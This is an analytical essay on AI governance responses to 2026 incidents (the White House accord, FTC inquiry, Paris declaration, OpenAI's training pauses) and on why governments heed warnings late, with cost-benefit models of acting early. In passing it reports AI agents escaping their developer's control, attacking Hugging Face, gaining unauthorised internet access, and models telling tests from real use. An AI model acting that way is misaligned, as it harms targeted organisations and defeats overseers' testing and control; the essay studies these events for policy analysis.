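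Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not seem to cover the rest of the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a turn away from the June executive order. The change is smaller than that suggests, because both are voluntary. However, the June order gave the government a part in testing, while the accord has companies hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit those auditors, although her firm sells the accredited assessments she discusses.

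CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, and undertook to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to announce by then how they would introduce the internal controls, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, the date by which the board committees "will aim to" meet. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but this reveals little about what the auditor is allowed to see. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported around the time of the signing that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but the deadlines announced in December were still voluntary.

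The accord also leaves the pace of development, the subject of the employees' letter, to the companies. Trump had refused to intervene. Three days before the signing, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

### The American inquiries

Federal investigators have more power over the companies than the accord gives anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, and presents the investigation as part of the enforcement pressure that followed the summer's break-ins. However, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that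 the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the incident may have widened the investigation but cannot have started it. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI is more clearly a response, since he opened it in September over the breach.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by early February 2027. The group, whose vice chairs include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, is considering whether existing liability laws make AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. If they do, companies could face penalties without any new law. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors.

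### Beijing and Paris

The United States and China reached their agreement at a summit in Washington in late September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes statements from both governments, which had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November.

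In a speech reported on 11 November by Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were creating a direct line to notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their models. He said they also intended to share methods of testing new models before release. Neither government needs to believe any particular forecast to find such a line useful, but it would help them only after something had gone wrong.

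The leaders of nine countries and nine companies made written commitments that went further on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the findings that are not sensitive. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This wording fits the incidents, which involved models that companies were still testing, but the declaration does not mention any incident of 2026. It cites earlier work, including the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

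The declaration is vaguest about reporting incidents. Its signatories recognise the value of sharing information on them and of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism would help". Britain, France and Japan signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face itself. The United States and China did not, nor did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, although all four companies had signed the White House accord. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

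| Response | Date in 2026 | What existed before | Reason given | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July | Letters of 2023 and 2025 | AI doing AI research | None |
| OpenAI's first pause | Announced 18 August | An unused plan for joint pauses | A model's escape | Company's own decision, ended |
| Amodei's essay | 12 September | METR's work inside Anthropic | AI doing AI research | None |
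| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | The same unused plan | Unauthorised internet access | Company's own decision, ended |
| US-China channel | 25 September | A plan announced before the leaders met | Future incidents | No formal agreement |
| White House accord | 29 September | Audit rules in Illinois | Dangerous uses, and hacking by models | Voluntary |
| FTC inquiry | Start disputed | Consumer-protection law | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | Can compel evidence |
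| Paris declaration | 9 November | Seoul commitments of 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Voluntary |

### Did the incidents achieve what forecasts had not?

The argument that the incidents prompted action rests mostly on how quickly the action followed. No leading company is known to have stopped training because of the 2023 letter, but OpenAI stopped training twice within ten weeks of Hugging Face disclosing the attack, and six companies signed an accord with the president within eleven weeks. OpenAI also gave the escapes as its reason for pausing.

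The pauses did little to slow progress, however. If all progress had stopped during the 11-day pause, METR's time horizon, at its latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), would afterwards have been shorter than otherwise by:

1 − 2^(−11/110) ≈ 7 percent

The true effect was presumably smaller, because OpenAI used the time to repair its defences and other companies carried on. OpenAI never claimed that the pause was meant to slow the field, and the repairs may have been well worth the 11 days. But the incidents led to a pause for repairs, not the six-month halt that the 2023 letter called for.

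The government acted more forcefully on test results than on actual incidents, which is harder to reconcile with the view that incidents achieve what forecasts cannot. In June, officials forced two Anthropic models off the market for weeks because of what the models could do in tests. After agents had broken into real companies, the same administration accepted voluntary promises. Officials may have seen less need to intervene because the AI companies had already stopped training on their own. It may also be easier for a government to restrict a single model than to impose rules on a whole industry.

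The companies reacted more strongly to the July 2026 attack than to the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Part of the explanation is that outsiders had misused a company's product in the earlier case, whereas OpenAI's own agents carried out the July attack and OpenAI could stop training them. An incident may prompt action fastest when the organisation that caused it can also fix the problem. This would explain why the pauses came within weeks, while measures that needed agreement between rivals or governments remained voluntary.

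### How much had earlier forecasts prepared?

The other reading is that the response relied on work by people who had expected such incidents for years. METR and Redwood Research already knew how to investigate AI agents, so they could publish reports on the Hugging Face attack within six weeks of its disclosure. Legislators had written audits into law before the incidents. The Paris signatories could refer to commitments made in Seoul and to an existing network of institutes that measure and evaluate advanced AI.

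This explains the content of the responses better than the incidents do. Officials can quickly produce one-page promises of audits and board committees when the parts already exist. But that doesn't show the forecasts were necessary, because outside audits are routine in finance and cybersecurity, and a White House that wanted a quick agreement could have borrowed them from there.

Much of the preparation also went unused or did not fit what happened. No company adopted the scheme for coordinated pausing. California's SB 53, the American law most plainly based on expectations of catastrophe, was in force in July, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, because the attack did no known serious harm and the main exception to the law's harm requirement does not cover models being tested. Legislators had foreseen that a model might escape its developer's control,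 but not that this would happen during a test.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", many of whom had spent their careers on the problem, also thought the preparation was poor. Less than two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. Earlier work had given companies and officials ways to investigate an incident and promise better checks, but they would have had no agreed way to slow down together even if Trump had wanted one.

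## Why are warnings often heeded only after something goes wrong?

Governments have neglected many dangers far more familiar than AI. Political scientists have studied this neglect most closely for floods, storms and oil spills, where they can compare what officials did before and after many disasters. They disagree about why it happens, and the remedy depends on the cause. A better forecast may help an official who hasn't noticed a problem, but it will do little to persuade one who expects to lose votes, or a technological race, by acting on it.

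### What voters reward

An official who pays for a flood defence bears the cost now, but the benefit may come after she has left office, and voters may not reward her for preparing. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness.

One study combined county election results with data on federal spending and disaster damage for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time and accounted for nationwide swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as always voting Republican or often flooding, don't by themselves explain the result. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The effect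 of preparedness spending on the vote was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1 percent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. In money, that is:

Damage avoided: 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million
Extra spending: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million
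Return: 49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.37 for each dollar

This estimate counts only one four-year cycle. Adding later cycles, assuming 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual wear on the defences, brings the total to about $15. The standard error implies that the one-cycle return could plausibly be between about $1.60 and $13. The estimate is also an average, and the next project may be less useful than those the government chose first. But even the bottom of the range is more than the dollar spent. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

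Spending over three years had about the same effect as spending in the last one, so voters were not simply forgetting everything before election year. They rewarded the president's party only for relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not for relief for public purposes, such as clearing debris. They may therefore have been responding more to receiving money than to relief itself. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward it in that form.

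Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are interested only in disaster relief, not prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge this in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent wanted the government to prioritise prevention, while 20 percent preferred relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and most of the support remained after respondents were given arguments for relief. The sample was not random, and respondents could favour prevention without giving anything up. Stronger evidence comes from their finding that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

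Both findings can be right if voters want prevention but don't know who provided it. Television crews film rescues more readily than drainage works. Politicians may then mistake voters' silence about prevention for indifference. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. If so, an official could win votes by making preparedness visible. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency tried this with Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in participating counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between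 the counties.

### Prevention that works leaves nothing to see

Voters can credit an official with preventing harm only if they know what would have happened without her. People credited Project Impact with limiting the damage when an earthquake struck the Seattle area in February 2001. The Bush administration cancelled the programme the same day. Credit is harder to give when a measure prevents the event altogether, because there is no damage to compare. For example, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing computers before 1 January 2000 and little went wrong, but people still argue about whether the repairs were needed.

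The same will be true of many measures on frontier AI. If a repair OpenAI made during its 11-day training pause prevented a serious escape in November, nobody will see that escape, but the company's investors can see that training stopped for 11 days. Preventing the harm can even damage the credibility of the person who warned of it, because an averted danger looks much like a false alarm.

### Scarce attention

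Officials can deal with only a few problems at once. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a proposal advances when three largely independent streams meet: a problem people have noticed, a workable solution, and a political mood that favours action. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls the brief periods when the streams meet "policy windows". According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone uses them. They add that somebody may have to prepare the solution in advance, because attention often moves on before officials can develop one.

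A measured trend often fails to open a policy window by itself. Kingdon thought problems usually need a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience, and he called such a push a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses Thomas Birkland's narrower definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

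This helps to explain why demonstrations of AI have influenced governments more than charts have. METR's time horizon doubles every few months, but there is no particular day when everyone learns that the situation has changed. ChatGPT's release and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview each marked such a day. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal possible harm, so a test result could play the same role as a disaster.

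Only some focusing events lead to prevention. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of them change which issues dominate a field, and that the outcome depends partly on which groups are organised in that field. Birkland's lecture slides give an example from the US Congress, where witnesses at earthquake hearings also discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards, while witnesses at hurricane hearings talked about relief. Frontier AI is closer to the earthquake case because it has organised specialists with proposals ready. The audits and evaluations they proposed appeared in the agreements of 2026.

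The attention account explains the past more easily than it predicts the future. DeLeo and colleagues accept that nobody can know beforehand how much influence an event will have. An analyst can therefore say afterwards that a window was open whenever a law passed and closed whenever one failed. School shootings draw enormous attention in the United States but seldom change policy, so attention is at best one of several things that action requires.

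### Why an official may doubt a warning

An official may also read a warning carefully and decide against acting. People who work on preventing wars call this the warning-response gap. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant who knew where militias had hidden weapons. The informant suspected a plan to exterminate Tutsis. Dallaire proposed to seize the weapons, but his superiors refused. The warning rested on one informant, and Dallaire could not rule out a trap. A raid would also have put peacekeepers at risk a few months after American soldiers had died in Somalia. The genocide began in April and killed more than half a million people.

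Dallaire's superiors had grounds to question the source of the warning and reasons to dislike what it implied. These are hard to separate, because people look harder for flaws in a warning when believing it would have unwelcome consequences. The former head of the US cybersecurity agency, writing in Oman Observer, says institutions discount evidence because acting before a danger is certain seems costly or alarmist. For example, before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a contractor's engineers warned that cold could damage the seals on its rockets, but accepting their advice would have meant postponing the launch.

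Past false alarms make matters worse, and for rare dangers even a good warner will produce many of them. Suppose a danger arises in one year out of a hundred. An adviser raises the alarm in 90 percent of the dangerous years and 10 percent of the safe ones. Over a thousand years she would give:

Correct alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
False alarms: 990 × 0.1 = 99
Chance that an alarm is correct: 9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8 percent

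A minister who has watched her first ten alarms come to nothing may stop listening. Yet her next alarm still makes the danger about eight times as likely as in an ordinary year. (Whether 8 percent is enough to justify a measure depends on what the measure costs.)

People who warn about AI face each of these obstacles. Twentieth-century predictions of human-level AI did not come true by the dates given. Many of the most prominent warnings now come from companies that sell the technology and, as the FTC's chairman has suggested, might gain from rules that keep competitors out. A government that fully believed the warnings might have to slow an industry it relies on for growth. None of this makes the warnings wrong, but it gives officials who want to wait easy reasons to do so.

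### Competition instead of ignorance

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that international AI rules have failed because competition makes binding coordination close to impossible, not because of a lack of foresight. The United States leads the field and sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Countries without frontier companies want access to the technology more than they want limits on it.

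Companies have similar incentives, since disclosure and inspection put a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals gain from secrecy and speed. Governments can't easily overrule them. Europe set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act, while the largest cloud companies were expected to invest more than $500 billion worldwide in 2026. While the act was being negotiated, France and Germany successfully pushed for weaker rules on general-purpose models because they feared for their competitiveness. On this account, a more accurate forecast changes little, and might speed up the race if it convinced each side that the winner would gain a lasting advantage.

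Wilkinson and colleagues overstate their case when they say that foresight is not lacking, because they also describe failures of attention and understanding. They write that decision-makers treat AI as a peripheral concern, that people still poorly understand the consequences of failure, and that the diplomats who would have to negotiate an agreement are largely unaware of AI's implications. They would make a stronger argument by saying that foresight would not be enough even if everyone had it.

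The two accounts make different predictions, and events up to the end of 2026 provide some evidence for each.

| Situation | If inattention is the obstacle | If competition is the obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders already accept the danger | They act | They wait for their rivals | Company leaders called for a slower pace but made no joint slowdown |
| An incident suddenly attracts attention | Binding rules become likely | Mostly voluntary or cheap measures follow | The White House accord of September 2026 was voluntary |
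| A rule would protect responsible companies from being undercut | It stalls while few people are watching | It passes fairly easily | Congress had not required DNA screening, although much of the industry supported it |
| A government can restrict its own companies | It does so once it notices the danger | It refuses, or keeps the cost low | Europe and California passed binding rules, and Washington restricted two Anthropic models for weeks |

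Competition best explains why nobody has limited the pace of AI development. By September 2026 the subject had the attention of presidents and company heads, and Trump still refused to slow development. Competition explains much less well why Congress did not make DNA screening compulsory, since such a rule would have helped the companies that already screened. So inattention probably matters more for cheap protective measures, and competition for anything that might make a country or company lose its lead.

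A cleaner test of whether competition delays action would need competition to ease without a new crisis. This might happen if engineers invented a way to confirm that a rival had paused training without seeing its model weights, which would remove China's main objection to inspection. If Washington and Beijing then agreed to limits without a crisis, that would show competition had been the obstacle, whereas if neither government took much interest, there must have been other obstacles too.

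### The hope for a warning shot

Some people who expect governments to ignore forecasts hope that a warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe, will prompt them to act. Sputnik is the best example. An American admiral called the satellite "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", and experts learned little from it technically, since the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile two months earlier. But the launch alarmed people because they understood that a rocket able to carry a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead.

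The proposals taken up after Sputnik had been made before it. After the Second World War, Vannevar Bush, the government's chief scientific organiser, had recommended a national science foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million. Congress created the foundation but gave it only $3.5 million in its first full year. Sputnik did much to increase its funding. Kingdon's account would predict this, since the solution was ready and the political mood favoured any measure against the Soviet Union.

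Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that advocates rely too heavily on a wake-up call. It may never come, partly because safeguards could stop amateurs from causing small disasters. The first serious harm might then come from a well-resourced group that had bypassed the safeguards or stolen a model, and its attack could be far too large to serve as a mere warning. Job losses could also build up slowly, with no single month bad enough to make headlines. Leicht also argues that near-misses rarely serve as wake-up calls, because a test that catches a dangerous model hardly ever becomes a news story.

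People might also miss the shock, or not realize that AI was involved. A cyberattack planned by AI can look like the work of an unusually skilled criminal group. Investigators may trace a pandemic to its source only years later, after the public has lost interest. Meanwhile, governments would strengthen firewalls or hospitals, which may be useful but would leave the AI models unchanged.

Finally, the alarm might concern the wrong problem. If a deepfake caused a stock market panic, legislators would probably regulate deepfakes, and people worried about loss of control would gain little. Leicht believes the first shock matters most, because politicians take positions then and seldom reconsider them. He recommends better methods for tracing harm to AI, and alliances with groups, such as trade unions, that might become prominent after a different kind of shock.

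The incidents of 2026 support some of these objections. Near-misses did prompt action, since agents that had killed nobody led OpenAI to stop training and probably influenced the White House accord. But governments mostly responded with voluntary measures, so near-misses may prompt weaker action than real disasters. Anthropic and OpenAI also recognised the attacks of 2025 and 2026 as the work of AI, because each company had records of what its own models had done. If attackers ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no company would have such records, and Leicht's worry about unrecognised shocks would be much more serious.

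His claim about the first shock is less convincing. ChatGPT, Mythos Preview and the July attack each preceded a new round of measures. DeLeo and colleagues also cite evidence that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, rather than after a one-off event. Several small incidents may therefore prompt more action than one large one, if somebody connects them.

### What crises have left behind

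Crises sometimes produce lasting prevention. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of oil. The spill ended a legislative deadlock that had lasted fourteen years, according to the publisher's description of Birkland's *After Disaster*. The following year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which changed how companies prevent and respond to spills and still applies today.

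After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of levees and flood protection. It was meant to finish in 1978, but officials moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. The outcome may have differed from that of the oil spill partly because Congress needed to pass a law only once, while New Orleans needed money and political interest for decades. Protection against AI may need both legislation and lasting support, since a safety law does little if the agency enforcing it loses its staff.

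Leicht's example of misdirected action is the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. He presents it as a response to German rearmament, but France started building it before Hitler took power, so it is a poor example of the effects of sudden alarm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a better one. They led to much stronger aviation security but also drew attention away from other dangers. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire services, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to the new priority given to terrorism.

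In their county data, relief spending rose with disaster damage, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. The comparison used damage and spending from the same three years, so it could miss a slower response. Still, if ordinary disasters reliably taught governments to prepare, some sign of it should have appeared. Famous cases such as Exxon Valdez are probably exceptions.

A disaster elsewhere can occasionally prompt people to act before one happens to them. In January 2005 California's water department warned that old levees exposed the state's Central Valley to severe flooding, but large-scale work began only after voters had seen New Orleans flooded. In 2006 they approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64 percent in favour, including majorities in counties that would gain little directly. If a serious AI accident happened in one country, others might still have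 time to protect themselves, unless the same model was running everywhere.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Lists of ignored warnings include only those that proved correct, so they exaggerate how often people ignore good advice. Suppose officials receive 200 serious warnings, act on 100 and ignore 100, and ten of the ignored warnings prove correct. Commissions investigating those ten disasters would find an ignored warning before each one, and could easily conclude that officials never listen. Yet these officials acted on half of the warnings, and 90 of the 100 they ignored were false alarms.

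Hindsight also makes past warnings look clearer than they were. In the summer of 2001, an FBI memo from Phoenix drew attention to suspicious students at Arizona flight schools. At the time, it was one of a great many reports, most of which led nowhere. The former cybersecurity chief, who cites the memo, concedes that disasters make earlier ambiguous signs look obvious.

The lists also leave out cases where people ignored a sound warning and were lucky, which can bias them in the opposite direction. A government that takes a one-in-ten risk of disaster will usually avoid the disaster, and nobody will hold an inquiry. We therefore can't tell from the lists whether officials ignore too many warnings or about the right number.

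A fair test has to start from the warnings and follow them forward. Researchers could take every warning about frontier AI that reached a particular legislature in 2023, record its probability, date and recommended measure, and then see what officials did and what happened. Some of the evidence on disasters already avoids relying on a selection of famous failures. Healy and Malhotra, for example, based their finding about voters on counties where nothing had gone wrong as well as those where something had.

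## When is an uncertain forecast reason enough to act now?

An official who ignores a false alarm may have made the right choice, and one who acts on every warning will waste a great deal of money. To judge either fairly, we have to set aside how things turned out and consider how likely the danger was, what the remedy would have cost, and how well it would have worked. For example, an 8 percent chance of a fire is a good reason to buy a smoke alarm, but probably not to sell the house.

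### What a probability leaves out

Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend conditional forecasts to fix this, but in their experience agencies rarely build forecasts into their plans unless senior officials direct them to.

More accurate forecasts would not solve this problem. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their numbers might have been exactly right, but the company's strategy also depended on whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, which the planners had not seriously considered.

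A simple rule shows what an official needs besides the forecast. Let p be the chance of the danger, L the loss if it happens, r the share of that loss a measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure in the same units as L. On average, the measure is worth more than it costs if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose p is 2 percent, L is 1,000 and C is 4. Then:

If r = 0.3: 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 6, which is more than 4
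If r = 0.1: 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2, which is less than 4

The forecast is the same in both cases, but only the more effective measure is worth adopting.

The rule also shows when a disagreement about the probability matters. With r at 0.3, the measure breaks even at a probability of 4 / 300, or about 1.3 percent. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks it is more than 10 percent within a decade. Harford also cites a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, but if each person used their estimate as p, Irving and Hubinger would both support the measure without having to settle whether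 10 or 50 percent is closer. Someone who believed the 0.5 percent figure would oppose it. Harford wonders whether people who trade such numbers are starting the serious conversation about policy or avoiding it.

If the possible loss is large enough, the rule can justify almost any measure. If L is a million, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster justifies a measure that costs 4 and averts a tenth of the loss, since the expected benefit is 10. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend any additional safety spending this way. One safeguard is to demand evidence for r, which is often easier to test than p. For example, a regulator can send DNA companies disguised orders and count how many they catch, whereas nobody can observe the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic.

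### What waiting is worth

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but an official can usually also wait and decide later. Economists value the ability to wait. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an investment it can't undo. *Metis AI* (2026) credits Arrow and Fisher with a similar result in environmental economics in 1974. They called the benefit of staying able to respond to new information "quasi-option value".

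Waiting is easy to add to the rule. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, a clear sign of it comes early enough for the measure to work as well as it would now. An official who waits pays for the measure only if the sign comes. The average gains are then:

Act now: prL − C
Wait: pq(rL − C)

Acting now is better if the first exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in rL on one side and those in C on the other gives:

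p(1 − q)rL > C(1 − pq)

The left side is the protection lost by waiting when no sign comes in time. The right side is the average saving from not paying unless a sign comes. With the first set of numbers:

6(1 − q) > 4(1 − 0.02q)
6 − 6q > 4 − 0.08q
2 > 5.92q
q < 0.34

An official who sees more than about a one-in-three chance of a timely sign should wait, even though the measure's expected benefit is 1.5 times its cost. If that chance is 50 percent, acting now gains 2 and waiting gains about 3.

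The weaker measure, with r at 0.1, loses 2 on average if the official adopts it today. But adopting it only after a clear sign gains 1.92q, which is positive for any q above zero. A government can therefore reasonably reject a measure today and still keep it ready in case a clear sign appears.

These numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out a great deal. A sign may be false, and a danger can do some harm before a clear sign appears. A measure may become harder to pass as the industry that opposes it grows. The formula also treats a loss of 1,000 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100, which many people would reject if the larger loss meant nobody survived.

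It also treats waiting as a single step, although an official can reconsider every month. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a more general rule, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two are equal. Hazards that could strike in the meantime also count against waiting. Applied roughly to a safety law, the rule implies that legislators should stop studying and vote if another month of study would make the law 2 percent more valuable but the danger has a 3 percent chance of arriving within that month.

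### Starting when systems are still weak

A warning sign comes in time only if people can still put the measure in place before the danger begins. Suppose a measure takes 24 months to put in place, and the danger begins when METR's time horizon reaches a certain level. On the faster recent trend, the horizon doubles about every four months, or about six times in 24 months, so people would have to start by the time it reached about 1/64 of the dangerous level. On the older trend of seven months, it would double about 3.4 times, and they would have to start by about 1/11.

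| Lead time | Share of the dangerous level at which work must start, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 74% |
| 12 months | 13% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| 36 months | 0.2% | 2.8% |

If AI systems became dangerous once they could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, work on the 24-month measure would have to start when they could do tasks of about 38 minutes on the faster trend, or 3.7 hours on the slower one. Few legislators would treat the ability to do half an hour of programming as an emergency. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds and that the dangerous level is known, but nobody knows what that level is.

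A fast takeoff, in which AI speeds up its own development, would leave even less time. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through the 24 months, there would be nine doublings instead of six, and work would have to start at 1/512 of the dangerous level.

The value of q therefore depends on the measure as well as the danger. It may be close to 1 for a developer that can cut off a model within an hour, but close to 0 for hospitals that need three years to replace their computers, so waiting for evidence makes sense only for some measures.

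Officials can also raise q by doing the slow part of the work early. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a third option for firms between full deployment and waiting. A firm can run a pilot, which teaches it something and leaves the later decision open. A regulator could similarly draft a rule, hire testers and try out the tests on models that companies volunteer. Suppose q is 20 percent, and that spending 0.5 on such preparation would raise it to 80 percent:

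Act now: 6 − 4 = 2
Wait unprepared: 0.02 × 0.2 × 296 ≈ 1.2
Prepare, then wait: 0.02 × 0.8 × 296 − 0.5 ≈ 4.2

In this example, preparing is better than acting now as long as preparation raises q above about 42 percent and officials act when the sign comes. Triggers agreed in advance are meant to make officials more likely to act.

Governments can wait for visible job losses before changing labour policy, for example, but they have to prepare for those changes earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that it takes years of legislation and administration to build up retraining programmes, the money for larger unemployment payments, and benefits that move with a worker between jobs.

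### The case for acting early

Policymakers often have to decide without knowing p, q or r. They then risk either acting on thin evidence or waiting too long for proof, the evidence dilemma that California's legislative staff described. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

Advocates of early action mostly argue that q is low for the worst dangers. Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, doesn't claim that his 50 percent estimate is precise. He says researchers still disagree about fundamental questions, and he doesn't expect them to agree until it is too late to change course. Omni's *AI-forskaren* summarises an essay in which the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg argues that once an incident is too big to ignore, it is probably too late to intervene. The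 *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk in time.

How fast people learn about the danger also matters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses climate policy as an example. Waiting can be the best choice when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more when they learn slowly and the climate may soon reach a tipping point. Frontier AI looks closer to the second case, since Bengio and colleagues find that capabilities improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. That lowers q further, because the sign might not appear in the tests.

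Demanding too much evidence before acting can also make that evidence harder to collect, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. For example, a legislature that refuses to require incident reports until it has proof of serious incidents may never learn of them. This is a strong argument for reporting and testing, which cost little and raise q, but a much weaker one for restricting AI itself.

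The amount of harm at stake also matters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends an "observe and mitigate" strategy for many risks, in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems and address the ones they find. But the company rejects this strategy for harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole. Its example is the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't learn by trial and error, so they had to rule it out through calculation. However, that precaution took unusually little effort, since it required the time of a few physicists and did not stop the project.

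Irving wants to pause AI development now, which would be far more expensive. If he is right about the probability, even a measure that averted a small share of the loss would be worth a lot. But a pause could fail if only some countries joined it, so he needs an argument about r as well as p. Sandberg's claim also seems too general. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was hard to ignore, but OpenAI still had time to repair its test environments. The claim may still hold for measures that take years.

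### The case for waiting

Google DeepMind warns that premature rules can reduce a technology's benefits without a matching reduction in harm. It cites airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe. The comparison is weak, because American deregulation in 1978 removed controls on fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. The example supports the widely accepted view that some regulation is wasteful, but not the claim that safety rules come too early.

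Other drawbacks are more relevant to AI. Sarma and colleagues note that large companies can afford to comply with badly designed rules more easily than start-ups can. Restrictions on open-source development could leave a few frontier developers with more power, and broad limits could hamper people who use AI to defend computer networks. Some researchers may also abandon useful projects that nobody will hear about. These losses are hard to count and easy to underweight beside a vivid disaster. Politicians tend to underweight prevention for much the same reason, so it isn't obvious which mistake they make more often.

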